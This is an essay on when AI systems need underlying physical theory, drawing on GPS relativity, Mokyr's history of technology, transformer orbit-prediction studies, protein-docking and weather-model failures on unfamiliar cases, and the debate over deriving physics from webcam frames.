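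Chemistry doesn't cover nuclear energy, because chemical reactions never turn one element into another. Splitting a uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts, while burning a carbon atom releases about 4. Chemistry alone would give an AI no reason to expect a fuel that releases 50 million times as much energy per atom.

Anderson, too, thought that studying a lower level is often useful. He believed that Brian Josephson would probably not have discovered the Josephson effect if nobody had understood superconductivity, and that effect had already made electromagnetic measurements far more accurate. He also expected that explaining genetics in terms of biochemistry would have great consequences.

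But most people who use these technologies can ignore the physics underneath. A circuit designer works with voltages and switching times, and a surgeon with a laser needs to know its wavelength and power. Even the quantum mechanics that explains silicon and lasers mostly dates from the 1920s and is a higher-level theory than the Standard Model. It treats nuclei as simple charged particles and doesn't include quarks.

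### Using a correction without its theory

An engineer can also use a result from fundamental physics without understanding it. *Galileo L10 Satellites*, a study of Europe's counterpart to GPS, gives the correction for elliptical orbits as

Δt = F e √a sin E.

Here e is the orbit's eccentricity, a is half its longest diameter, E is an angle that marks the satellite's place in the orbit, and F is a fixed number, −4.442807309 × 10⁻¹⁰ in units of seconds and metres. A programmer who knows nothing about relativity, or a machine doing the same job, can copy this formula into a receiver as it stands.

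One objection is that somebody had to derive the formula first, which took some effort in the case of GPS. Kaiser describes how physicists, engineers and military officials argued for nearly a decade, beginning in the mid-1970s, over how to build relativity into the system. Outside theorists complained about errors and secrecy, and relativity experts advising the Air Force replied that these critics knew little about engineering.

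Kaiser writes that few people doubted that relativity mattered. But the web page *GPS and relativity* quotes the physicist Carroll Alley, who recalled that some Air Force and contractor staff questioned whether the effects were real. He says they were satisfied only when a Naval Research Laboratory group measured the gravitational shift on a test satellite in 1977.

That measurement weakens the reply, though, because a team that has measured how fast a clock runs in orbit can correct it without knowing why it runs fast. Operators still correct clocks this way for other reasons. Ashby reports that a launch can disturb the rubidium clocks on newer satellites, so operators measure each clock's rate in orbit and transmit the correction to receivers.

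A measured correction may stop working when conditions change. Ashby and Nelson describe an unexplained break in the clocks' frequencies when operators moved satellites to different orbits. Around 2000, physicists traced it to relativity. Changing the size of an orbit by 20 kilometres alters the clock's rate by a few parts in 10¹³, or tens of nanoseconds a day. Ashby and Nelson also use the theory where there is nothing yet to measure. From their figures, a clock on a satellite that keeps pace with the rotation of Mars would gain about 9 microseconds in 24 hours over a clock on the Martian surface.

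A machine needs the underlying physical theory only when it can neither copy a correction nor find one by trial. It would need the theory, for example, to set up a navigation system that had to guide a landing on Mars from its first day.

### When the lower level matters

These cases suggest that a task needs a lower-level theory when it requires a precision, scale or energy outside the range in which people have tested the higher-level theory.

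Clocks show how the physics a model needs depends on the precision required. *A Space-Based Autonomous Timekeeping Method Based on Onboard Atomic Clocks* notes that the standard relativistic correction is good enough for clocks stable to about one part in 10¹⁵. Better clocks also require corrections for the Earth's bulge at the equator and the tidal pull of the Sun and Moon. According to Ashby and Nelson, the bulge causes a periodic error of 24 picoseconds, equivalent to almost a centimetre of distance. A driver can ignore that error, but a geologist measuring the movement of continents might not be able to.

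The same material can need a different theory at a smaller scale. Water flows through carbon nanotubes a few nanometres wide much faster than the usual pipe formulas predict. Those formulas assume that the water touching the wall stands still, but it slides along the smooth carbon almost without friction. In a household pipe, that much sliding would make no noticeable difference. In transistors, electrons leak through an insulating layer once it is only a nanometre or two thick. Higher energies can also require a different theory, most clearly in nuclear fission, which involves far higher energies than any chemical reaction.

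The rule refers to the tested range because an agent often can't calculate where its theory will fail. The formula mgh doesn't contain the Earth's radius, so someone who knew only that formula couldn't tell that it would be 6 percent out at 400 kilometres. They could know, however, that nobody had checked it above the height of a mountain. The theory may still hold outside the tested range, and if a trial takes few resources, the agent can test it. If failure would do serious damage, the agent has good reason to look for a deeper theory first.

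When a model needs a deeper theory, that theory is usually just one level down. A nuclear reactor designer has to go below chemistry to nuclear physics, but no further. The designer takes the probability that a neutron will split a uranium nucleus from tables based on measurement, because nobody can calculate it accurately from the Standard Model.

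## Techniques and predictions that work without the underlying law

Engineers relied on measured tables long before nuclear reactors existed. In 1718 Henry Beighton published a table for Thomas Newcomen's steam engine, which pumped water out of mines. Mine owners could look up how wide a cylinder they needed to raise 48 to 440 hogsheads of water an hour by 15 to 100 yards. The laws of thermodynamics, which limit how much work an engine can get from heat, were formulated more than a century later.

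The economic historian Joel Mokyr cites such tables as useful knowledge that fell short of a theory (*The European Enlightenment, the Industrial Revolution, and Modern Economic Growth*, 2007). He distinguishes *propositional knowledge* of what the world is like, such as the fact that air has weight, from *prescriptive knowledge* of how to do something, such as the instructions for building a pump. His *Knowledge, Technology, and Economic Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (1999) takes a test for telling the two apart from the philosopher Michael Polanyi: a proposition can be right or wrong, but an action can only succeed or fail.

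Propositional knowledge in this sense includes much more than science, such as Beighton's table and what sailors know about ocean currents. Every technique rests on some propositional knowledge, but sometimes people know only that the technique works.

### Engines before thermodynamics

In Newcomen's engine, steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and the air outside pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The idea came partly from science. In his Nobel lecture, Mokyr (2025) traced it from Evangelista Torricelli's discovery of atmospheric pressure in 1643 to Otto von Guericke's vacuum pump and then to Denis Papin's model steam engine of 1707.

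Choosing the size of an engine takes little more than that. Suppose the piston and the pump hang from opposite ends of a beam with equal arms. Let D be the piston's diameter, d the pump's diameter, h the height of the column of water, ρ the density of water, g the acceleration due to gravity, and p the pressure that effectively pushes the piston. The engine can just lift the water when

(D/d)² = ρgh / p.

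For a height of 50 yards, or 46 metres, ρgh is about 450,000 pascals. If leftover steam and friction use up half of atmospheric pressure, p is about 50,000 pascals, and the cylinder has to be three times as wide as the pump. An engineer could find p by testing an engine, without knowing what heat is.

An engineer can't use the formula to work out how much coal the engine ought to burn. Physicists building on work that Sadi Carnot began in 1824 eventually showed that an engine taking in heat at absolute temperature T₁ and giving it off at T₂ can turn at most 1 − T₂/T₁ of that heat into work. With steam at 100 °C and surroundings at 20 °C, the limit is 21 percent. Newcomen's engines reached about 1 percent at best, and nobody who had only the table could have known how much they could be improved.

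Historians disagree about how much the steam engine owed to theory. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Joel Mokyr's economy of ideas*, most historians of science credit tinkering, which puts them in conflict with Mokyr. Mokyr agrees, though, that the main inventions of 1760 to 1800 depended only weakly on science, and argues that science mattered more afterwards.

### Do poorly understood techniques stop improving?

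Mokyr argues that when people don't understand why a technique works, their attempts to improve it soon run into diminishing returns. People who understand it can adapt it to new uses, and above all they know what isn't worth trying. One of his examples is smallpox vaccination, which Edward Jenner discovered in 1796. It was a great success, but nobody developed a vaccine against another disease for more than 80 years, until scientists had worked out that germs cause infections.

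A poorly understood technique can also fail when conditions change. As Mokyr notes, people repeatedly discovered and then forgot that fresh fruit prevents scurvy. The British navy issued lemon juice from the 1790s but switched to limes in the 1860s. Limes contain much less vitamin C, and scurvy broke out on the navy's Arctic expedition of 1875. Vitamins were still unknown, so people had no good reason to expect limes to work worse than lemons.

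From 1811, mine engineers in Cornwall published monthly reports of how much water each steam engine raised per bushel of coal, so that everyone could copy the best designs. The average amount raised per bushel more than tripled over about three decades, although thermodynamics didn't yet exist in a form the engineers could have used. This is compatible with Mokyr's claim, which is only that improvement without understanding is slower and costs more, but it shows that people can improve a technique a lot by comparing results.

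Understanding does not produce a technique by itself either. In 1786 three leading French scientists published a paper on the chemistry of steel. Mokyr says it did not immediately improve steelmaking, and quotes a historian who thought only people who already knew how to make steel could have followed it.

Mokyr argues more broadly that in the eighteenth century the two kinds of knowledge began to reinforce each other, which kept the Industrial Revolution from petering out. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (Koschnick, 2026) tests this on about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. Koschnick used a language model to estimate how innovative each text was and how much it drew on the other kind of knowledge. In the early seventeenth century, texts that drew more on the other kind were no more innovative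 than the rest, or less so, but from about 1740 they were more innovative. Borrowing from unrelated fields such as poetry showed no such link to innovation. These correlations don't prove that the borrowing caused the innovation, but the timing fits Mokyr's account.

### A wheel that got faster

Historical records rarely show how well the people who improved a device understood it. Maxime Derex and colleagues measured this in an experiment with French students, published in 2019. The students worked in 14 chains of five, and each had five attempts to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a sloping track about a metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, so there were 20,736 possible arrangements. Each student after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds.

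The first students in the chains ended with wheels that took about 29 seconds on average to roll a metre. The fifth students cut this to about 25 seconds, and the fastest possible wheel would have taken about 23. The chains achieved roughly 70 percent of the possible gain in speed.

After their attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference. Random guessing would give about 3.3 correct answers. The first students averaged 4.6 and the fifth students 4.5, so understanding had not improved even though the wheels had.

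In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters, but their wheels improved no faster. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass starts, but only 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory received one that mentioned both. Those who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, apparently because they tried a narrower range of wheels. An incomplete theory can therefore hinder people when it keeps them from experimenting.

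The experiment suited trial and error, since attempts cost little and there were only four things to change. The students' choices weren't random either, and many put the weights in sensible places from the start. The physics also suggests an improvement that none of them could have made. For a balanced wheel that rolls without slipping on an axle of radius r, the acceleration is

a = g sin θ / (1 + I/(mr²)),

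where θ is the angle of the slope, m is the wheel's mass, and I is its moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to set spinning. A block sliding down the same slope without friction would take less than a second. The wheel takes so long because its axle is very thin, which makes I/(mr²) very large. The time is then nearly proportional to √I / r, so an axle twice as thick would cut it roughly in half. That is a much bigger gain than any arrangement of the weights could give, but the students had no way to change the axle. Trial and error finds improvements only among the things that people are able to vary and think of varying.

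### A network that predicts orbits

Machines can also predict well without the underlying law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star of half to five times the Sun's mass. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. The network had 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on 20 billion tokens (the units in which it reads its input).

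The network predicted positions very well on solar systems outside its training data, with an R² (the share of the variation in positions that it accounted for) above 0.9999. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

To test whether the network had also learned Newton's law of gravity, Vafa and colleagues *fine-tuned* it to predict the force on each planet, meaning that they trained it further on a small amount of data for this new task. They gave it the true force at 1 percent of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

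They repeated the test with about 10,000 simulated systems and then used *symbolic regression*, a search through possible formulas, to find a simple one that matched the network's predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search never returned this law. It found a different formula for each of five samples, including

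F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) and F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)).

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple learning method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples.

The result is better evidence that the network lacked Newton's law than that it had learned another definite rule. All five samples came from the predictions of a single fine-tuned network. If those predictions follow no simple rule, a search for formulas will return whatever happens to fit each sample, so getting five formulas doesn't show that the network contained five laws of gravity.

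The tests also largely avoided another possible objection, that the task was impossible. Light and heavy planets follow almost the same path around a star, so the path doesn't reveal the planet's mass, and the force can't be calculated without it. For our solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces on each planet so that its mass no longer mattered. In the larger test, they gave the network two true forces from every orbit, which is enough to work out the product of the masses. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the acceleration of each body reveals the mass of the other. Its predictions still implied the wrong law, with F proportional to m₁/eʳ, although this force at least gets weaker with distance.

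### What the network favours when it learns

The force test looks for one quantity. Vafa and colleagues also designed a test meant to work for any proposed world model, based on *inductive bias*, the kinds of pattern a learner favours when several fit the data. Someone who knows Newton's mechanics and sees a few examples of an unfamiliar quantity will first try explanations that involve masses, positions and velocities. A network that has learned the mechanics should do something similar.

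Their *inductive bias probe* is easiest to explain with a walker on a line of five squares. The network receives only a list of moves: left, right or stay. The *state* is the square where the walker ends up, so many different lists lead to the same state. The researchers give each square a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 lists, each paired with the label of its final square. They do this 100 times with new labels, each time checking how the network labels lists it was not trained on.

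If the network thinks in terms of squares, two lists that end on the same square should get the same label. Let m(x) be the label that the fine-tuned network gives to list x, and φ(x) the square where it ends. The probe measures

R = the share of pairs with m(x) = m(x′), among pairs with φ(x) = φ(x′),

D = 1 − the share of pairs with m(x) = m(x′), among pairs with φ(x) ≠ φ(x′).

The researchers rescale both scores, R and D, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. Both are needed because a network that gave every list the same label would have a perfect R but a D of zero. On the five-square line, a transformer scored only 0.48 for R and 0.68 for D, even though the next move it ranked most likely was always legal. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

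For orbits, where the state varies continuously, the probe checks whether the network treats similar states similarly. The network mostly did not, often giving different answers for orbits in nearly the same state and similar answers for orbits in very different states.

Vafa and colleagues also tried the board game Othello, in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over their opponent's discs. They trained networks on 20 million games, each written only as a list of the squares played. The transformer's top-ranked move was legal 99.9 percent of the time. Yet its R was 0.70, almost the same as an untrained transformer's, and its D was 0.62, lower than the untrained transformer's 0.84.

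Networks fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often made mistakes, but the boards they produced still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. Similarly, in the probe, the transformer was worse at telling two boards apart when they had the same legal moves (D of 0.46) than when their legal moves differed (D of 0.63). It had learned the distinctions between boards that mattered for its training task. This fits the theorem on world models, under which an agent needs to draw only the distinctions that its goals test.

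The networks had still learned a lot about the board. After fine-tuning, the trained transformer correctly identified which colour had more discs 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for an untrained one. Earlier researchers had read the positions of the discs from inside a similar network, and when they altered this internal representation of the board, the network's moves changed to match. A network can therefore use such a representation to choose moves without relying on it consistently when it learns something new.

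### Language models that can recite the law

Unlike the orbit network, language models have been trained on many physics books, so Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of three of them: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 times and the true size of the force at 10 of those times, and asked it to predict the size at the other 440. They told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun at the origin, but not that the numbers to predict were forces.

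Anyone who guessed that the forces followed Newton's law of gravitation could have calculated the last one with a pocket calculator. In the published example, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the force is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. The squared distance from the sun is 728.3, and multiplying it by the force gives 0.0212. Under Newton's law, this product stays the same for the whole orbit. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so the force must be 0.0212 / 656.5, or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

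Most of the models' answers were poor, and symbolic regression again failed to find Newton's law in them. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models date from 2025, so it is weak evidence of what newer ones can do. But it shows that a system may be able to state a law without recognising a problem the law would solve.

### Kepler's method and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the orbit network had missed the law partly because of how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. A network starts with no information about which tokens are neighbours, so it has to learn from the data that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this order only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. Points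 on a circular orbit ended up in four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

Using more intervals makes this problem worse. In a simplified experiment, the error in the learned order was proportional to V^1.33 / D^1.15, where V is the number of intervals and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of intervals therefore required about 2.2 times as much data to reach the same error.

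Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small mistakes built up from step to step until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. To prevent this, they added random noise to the past positions during training, so the networks learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, these networks predicted orbits better than the ones that used tokens, regardless of the amount of data.

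Even so, the force appeared clearly only after one more change, which was to limit how many past positions the network could see. Newton's mechanics needs only two. Let q(t) be the planet's position at time t, r its distance from the star, M the star's mass, G the gravitational constant and Δt a short time step. Then, approximately,

q(t + Δt) = 2q(t) − q(t − Δt) − GM q(t) Δt² / r³.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the star. A network that sees only two positions has to calculate something like this last term, which is the force per unit mass multiplied by Δt².

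A network that sees 100 positions has an alternative, which is to work out the shape of the orbit. Every ellipse with the star at one focus satisfies

r = p − e₁x − e₂y,

where x and y are the planet's coordinates and p, e₁ and e₂ are constants that give the ellipse's size, shape and direction. Three exact positions are enough to find the constants, and further positions help to average out errors. The network can then continue the curve, much as Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be decades before Newton published his law.

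Liu and colleagues searched the networks' internal activity for weighted sums that matched the force or the measurements of the ellipse. In networks given two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force but only about 0.9 for the ellipse. In networks given 100 positions, it was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. The networks given more positions also made better predictions.

This is strong evidence against the claim that good prediction requires the law. The data followed Newton's law exactly, but the network that represented the force best did not make the best predictions. One likely reason is that two positions give a poor estimate of speed. If each position is wrong by a small distance ε, the estimated movement per step can be wrong by 2ε, and over 50 steps this alone could put the planet off by 100ε. A curve fitted to 100 positions is much less sensitive to such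 errors.

The evidence that the two-position network found Newton's law is weaker. Every orbit in these experiments had the same value of GM, so the force per unit of mass depended only on the planet's position, whereas Vafa and colleagues had varied the star's mass. Finding the force inside a network also doesn't prove that the network uses it. Showing that would take a test like the Golden Gate Bridge experiment. Liu and colleagues also knew what to look for, and getting a machine to write down an unknown law is a separate problem, which researchers have tackled with systems built to recover equations.

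Liu and colleagues speculate that a model of the mechanism would be better in situations unlike the training data. Suppose a star suddenly lost half its mass. A planet in a circular orbit would then be moving at exactly escape speed and would never return. Someone who continued the old circle would expect the planet back after one orbit, while someone who knew Newton's law would only have to change the star's mass, M, to get the new path right. The two-position network would probably get the path wrong too, because it had learned the force for a single value of GM and had no input for the star's mass.

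### Proteins with altered binding sites

Similar problems occur in systems that scientists already use. Many drugs work by attaching to a pocket in a protein, and programs such as AlphaFold 3 can predict how a small molecule will fit into the pocket. These programs learn mainly from structures that laboratories have measured. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill published a test of whether four of them (AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1) had learned the physics that holds the molecule in place.

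One of their examples was CDK2, an enzyme that helps control cell division. It binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy for many processes in cells. The researchers changed every amino acid in contact with ATP to glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of what had held the ATP in place. The programs still put ATP in the same pocket and in much the same position. In another version, the researchers used phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that should leave no room for ATP in the pocket. The predictions remained biased towards the original site, and in some of them atoms overlapped, which is physically impossible.

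The test has some weaknesses. Nobody made these altered proteins in a laboratory, so their true structures are unknown. The glycine version is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the protein's backbone helps hold ATP in CDK2, and the change leaves the backbone in place. The programs also have to put the molecule somewhere, even if it would not bind in reality. The phenylalanine version is harder to dismiss, because no correct structure contains overlapping atoms.

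Memorisation is a plausible explanation, because laboratories have published hundreds of structures of CDK2, most with something in that pocket. Peter Škrinjar and colleagues found more general evidence for this in 2025, using about 2,600 measured structures of proteins with small molecules, all published after the programs' training data ended. The programs did well on structures that resembled one in the training data and much worse on the rest. A chemist working on a familiar family of proteins may therefore get excellent predictions from a program that would mislead someone working on an unusual one.

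### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Conventional weather forecasting solves the equations of fluid flow and heat for the whole atmosphere, while AI weather models learn from decades of past weather. The AI models can match or beat conventional forecasts on most everyday measures with a fraction of the computing power, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run one as part of its regular service since 2025. But the most damaging storms are rare, so the models have few examples to learn from, and some future storms will be stronger than any on record.

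In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether such a model can extrapolate from weaker storms to stronger ones. They trained one version of the AI model FourCastNet on all the weather data from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data without tropical cyclones in categories 3 to 5, which have sustained winds of at least 178 kilometres an hour. The two versions forecast ordinary weather about equally well. The researchers then tested both on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with winds of at least 252 kilometres an hour. The version trained without the stronger storms could not forecast them accurately.

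The equations used in conventional forecasting don't have this particular limit. Close to the eye of a cyclone, the difference in pressure provides the force that keeps the air moving in a circle, so the wind speed v at distance R from the centre is approximately

v = √( (R/ρ) × dp/dR ),

where ρ is the density of the air and dp/dR is how quickly the pressure rises with distance. If the pressure rises four times as steeply, the wind is twice as fast, whether or not anyone has seen such a storm before. Conventional models can still underestimate the strongest cyclones, because they divide the atmosphere into cells several kilometres wide and describe clouds with rules partly fitted to past observations.

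Forecasts of record heat, cold and wind show a similar difference. In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared several leading AI models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with the European Centre's conventional model on weather that broke the records in the AI models' training data. The conventional model had smaller errors at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models tended to predict hot records as too cool and cold records as too warm, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the record by more.

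However, AI models can sometimes forecast weather that is missing from their training data for a region. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin, such as the North Atlantic, from FourCastNet's training data, the model still had some skill at forecasting category 5 storms there, presumably because the data still included such storms in other oceans. In April 2024, a storm brought Dubai about twice as much rain as the heaviest in GraphCast's training data for that region, and GraphCast forecast it eight days ahead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and two colleagues attributed this to similar or stronger storms elsewhere in the training data, and found no sign that the model had extrapolated from weaker ones.

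Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam found in 2024 that the AI weather model Pangu-Weather can behave realistically even in artificial conditions unlike its training data. When they added a steady source of heat to an average tropical atmosphere, the model produced the pattern of winds and waves that theory predicts. When they removed all the moisture from the air, hurricanes no longer formed. This suggests that the model had learned how parts of the atmosphere affect one another. But producing the right kind of response is easier than predicting the strength of a storm more intense than any in the training data.

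Systems that predict orbits, proteins and weather work well on cases similar to those in their data and often fail on others, as the British navy's scurvy remedy did when it switched from lemons to limes. Similarity to earlier cases matters more than the place or date of an event, which makes it hard to tell in advance where a system will fail. A storm unlike any before it in Dubai may resemble storms elsewhere in a global weather model's training data, while a few changes to the sequence of a long-studied protein can make it too different from the proteins in a model's training data.

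One possible remedy is to use conventional weather models to simulate storms stronger than any on record and add them to the training data. An AI model trained this way could forecast such storms without containing the equations that conventional models use, but the people who prepared its data would still need those equations.

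## How much physics a machine could work out for itself

Human physicists found the equations used in conventional weather models, and a machine can copy them. A machine without records of their work would have to reconstruct the equations from its own observations. People who write about AI disagree widely about how much it would have to observe.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks it would need very little data to work out physics. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might rank Newton's mechanics higher. He thinks a single frame might be enough if it also showed a bent blade of grass.

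He supports this with a story. Flickering stars send Earth one bit a second, which adds up to a grid of 4,194,304 bits after seven weeks. The people in the story are cleverer than we are, and they have ten years to study each grid before the next one arrives. From the first two they work out that the grids show objects in a five-dimensional space. From the third they learn how the objects accelerate, and from the fifth onwards every grid looks much as they expected. Yudkowsky argues that a machine could learn as much from each webcam frame. He accepts that one bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, but he thinks human scientists are far below that limit.

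A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that the frames don't contain the necessary evidence, however cleverly a machine studies them, but agreed that the first few would teach it a lot. If the apple turns slightly, marks near its centre move farther than marks near its edge, and some vanish round the side while others come into view. This suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame would show that the apple is speeding up.

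The numbers show how far this goes. Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second and its picture is 1,920 pixels across, covering a metre. An apple released at the first frame falls about 10 pixels by the second and another 31 by the third. Let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be the distances fallen, g the acceleration due to gravity and Δt the time between frames. Then

(y₃ − y₂) − (y₂ − y₁) = g Δt²,

which is about 21 pixels, or 11 millimetres. Three frames give exactly one number of this kind. The machine can't even check that the acceleration is constant, because some constant acceleration fits any three positions. It would need a fourth frame for that, and by the twentieth it would be learning almost nothing new from each one.

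Newton's law of gravity requires much more, namely that masses attract one another. titotal considers two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart. The force between them is

F = G m² / r² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons,

where G is the gravitational constant, m the mass of each apple and r the distance. Dividing by the mass gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. (titotal's figure is about ten times too low, because the post gives the same number for the acceleration as for the force.) In ten seconds each apple would move 1.3 nanometres towards the other, about 1/400,000 of a pixel. In the fifteenth of a second between the first frame and the third, it would move less than a thousandth of the width of an atom. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force several billion times stronger.

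The webcam shows two apples falling side by side with no apparent attraction between them. titotal points out that this looks like evidence against Newton's law of gravity. To keep the law, the machine would have to suppose that an object some 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture lies out of sight. It could more simply suppose that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. It also couldn't tell how gravity changes with distance, because over a fall of one metre, the inverse-square law makes gravity only three ten-millionths stronger at the bottom than at the top.

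General relativity is further out of reach. Near the Earth's surface, its corrections to Newton's theory are of the order of

GM / (Rc²) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰,

where M and R are the Earth's mass and radius and c is the speed of light. For an apple that has fallen 22 millimetres, that is less than the width of an atom.

The blade of grass doesn't help either. If a nearly straight blade of length L sticks out sideways, its tip sags by

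s = w L⁴ / (8B),

where w is its weight per unit of length and B its stiffness. A photograph shows s and L, so it gives only the ratio of w to B. A blade twice as heavy and twice as stiff would look the same, and the machine would not know the weight or the stiffness of either.

### Thinking of a theory and having reason to believe it

Several readers of titotal's post thought it treated the superintelligence too much like a clever student with a physics problem. They proposed judging the superintelligence against *Solomonoff induction*, the ideal that Yudkowsky also uses. An ideal reasoner of this kind considers every computer program that could have produced its data. It gives each program of L bits a starting weight of 2^(−L), which strongly favors short programs, and then discards the programs that the data contradict. One reader guessed that general relativity or quantum field theory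 would fit into less than a kilobyte, while a picture can hold a few megabytes. If so, the reasoner would reach these laws very early.

This defends one reading of Yudkowsky's claim, but it makes the apple irrelevant. The ideal reasoner has every theory on its list before the first frame. What the frames can change is how the theories compare. Let D be the frames, and let L_GR and L_N be the lengths in bits of general relativity and Newton's theory. By Bayes' rule,

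P(GR | D) / P(N | D) = 2^(L_N − L_GR) × P(D | GR) / P(D | N).

The last fraction compares how well the two theories predict the frames. Their predictions differ by too little for a webcam to detect, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. If general relativity took 100 more bits to write down than Newton's theory, it would start out about 10³⁰ times less probable, and it would still be that much less probable after a million frames.

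One reader argued that general relativity may not be longer than Newton's theory, because its central equation is short and a reasoner who knew the mathematics of curved spaces as well as we know ordinary geometry might find it at least as natural. titotal doubted this, since anyone simulating a falling apple would use Newton's version or just a constant acceleration. The reader reasonably answered that a law can be simple to state but hard to compute. Even so, a reasoner who preferred general relativity on these grounds would be relying on its taste in theories rather than on evidence from the apple.

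Another reply is that a photograph contains evidence beyond the apple's fall. The lens bends red and blue light by different amounts, which leaves coloured fringes at the edges of objects. The apple's existence may be evidence too, because apples need chemistry, and a world with only Newton's mechanics would have no stable atoms. titotal answers that a webcam records only three broad bands of colour, far too few to reconstruct a spectrum. Both pictures in the post also came from computer graphics, and the software that drew them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so a machine that inferred deep physics from them would have been wrong.

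A reader also pointed out that a law of gravity doesn't predict any pixels by itself. The hypothesis has to specify a camera, where it points, and a scene that includes an apple and a planet. These additions probably take far more bits than the law. Because the ideal reasoner penalises total length, it might even prefer a more complicated law if that made the camera and the scene easier to describe.

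Yudkowsky's version of the ideal avoids this problem. The reasoner simulates whole universes with simple laws and looks for places in them where the data would appear, so it only has to specify where to look. That can take surprisingly few bits. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres and an age of about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so about 330 bits are enough to pick out one cubic metre at one second. But many events in quantum mechanics are random, and the reasoner would also have to specify the outcomes that led to this particular apple. Nobody knows how many bits that would take. No real machine could carry out the search either, because an exact quantum description of even a small object can be far too large to store.

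The debate therefore depends on what it means to consider a theory. Suppose the machine had to set the clocks on a navigation satellite after seeing only the apple. Newton's theory, special relativity and general relativity each require a different setting. The machine's list could include all three, along with countless others that nobody has thought of, but all would fit what it saw of the apple equally well, so it would have no grounds for choosing a setting.

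### What experiments add

A list of theories still helps a machine decide what to measure. titotal stresses that physicists got their evidence by isolating one influence at a time, usually with equipment built for the purpose. In 1798 Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between lead balls in a laboratory. He needed two balls of about 160 kilograms each to move two small ones on a hanging rod, and he enclosed the apparatus to keep out draughts. Video recorded for other purposes would not show an experiment like this.

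The classic evidence for general relativity took longer to collect. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and it turns 43 arcseconds a century (about a hundredth of a degree) faster than Newton's theory predicts. (titotal gives 38, an early estimate.) Astronomers needed many decades of observations to find this. The Sun also bends starlight passing close to it by 1.75 arcseconds, which astronomers first measured during an eclipse in 1919.

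With better instruments, a machine could find such evidence indoors. Raising a clock by a height h makes it run faster by a fraction gh/c², about one part in 10¹⁶ for each metre. In 2010, physicists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology detected the effect after raising one of two atomic clocks by 33 centimetres. But a machine starting from nothing would first have to learn enough quantum mechanics to build lasers and cool atoms. The evidence for one theory often depends on equipment that another theory made possible, so reconstructing physics would require a long series of experiments in roughly the right order. titotal expects an AI could go through them much faster than people did, but doesn't think it could skip them.

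### From measurements to equations

Some systems already turn measurements into laws. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, trace them back to BACON, a program that Pat Langley and his colleagues developed from the late 1970s. BACON looked for combinations of measured quantities that stay constant. Given each planet's distance from the Sun, a, and the length of its year, T, it tried out products and ratios until it reached Kepler's third law,

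a³ / T² = constant.

Jupiter is 5.20 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and its year is 11.86 times as long. Both a³ and T² are about 141, so their ratio is 1, as it is for the Earth.

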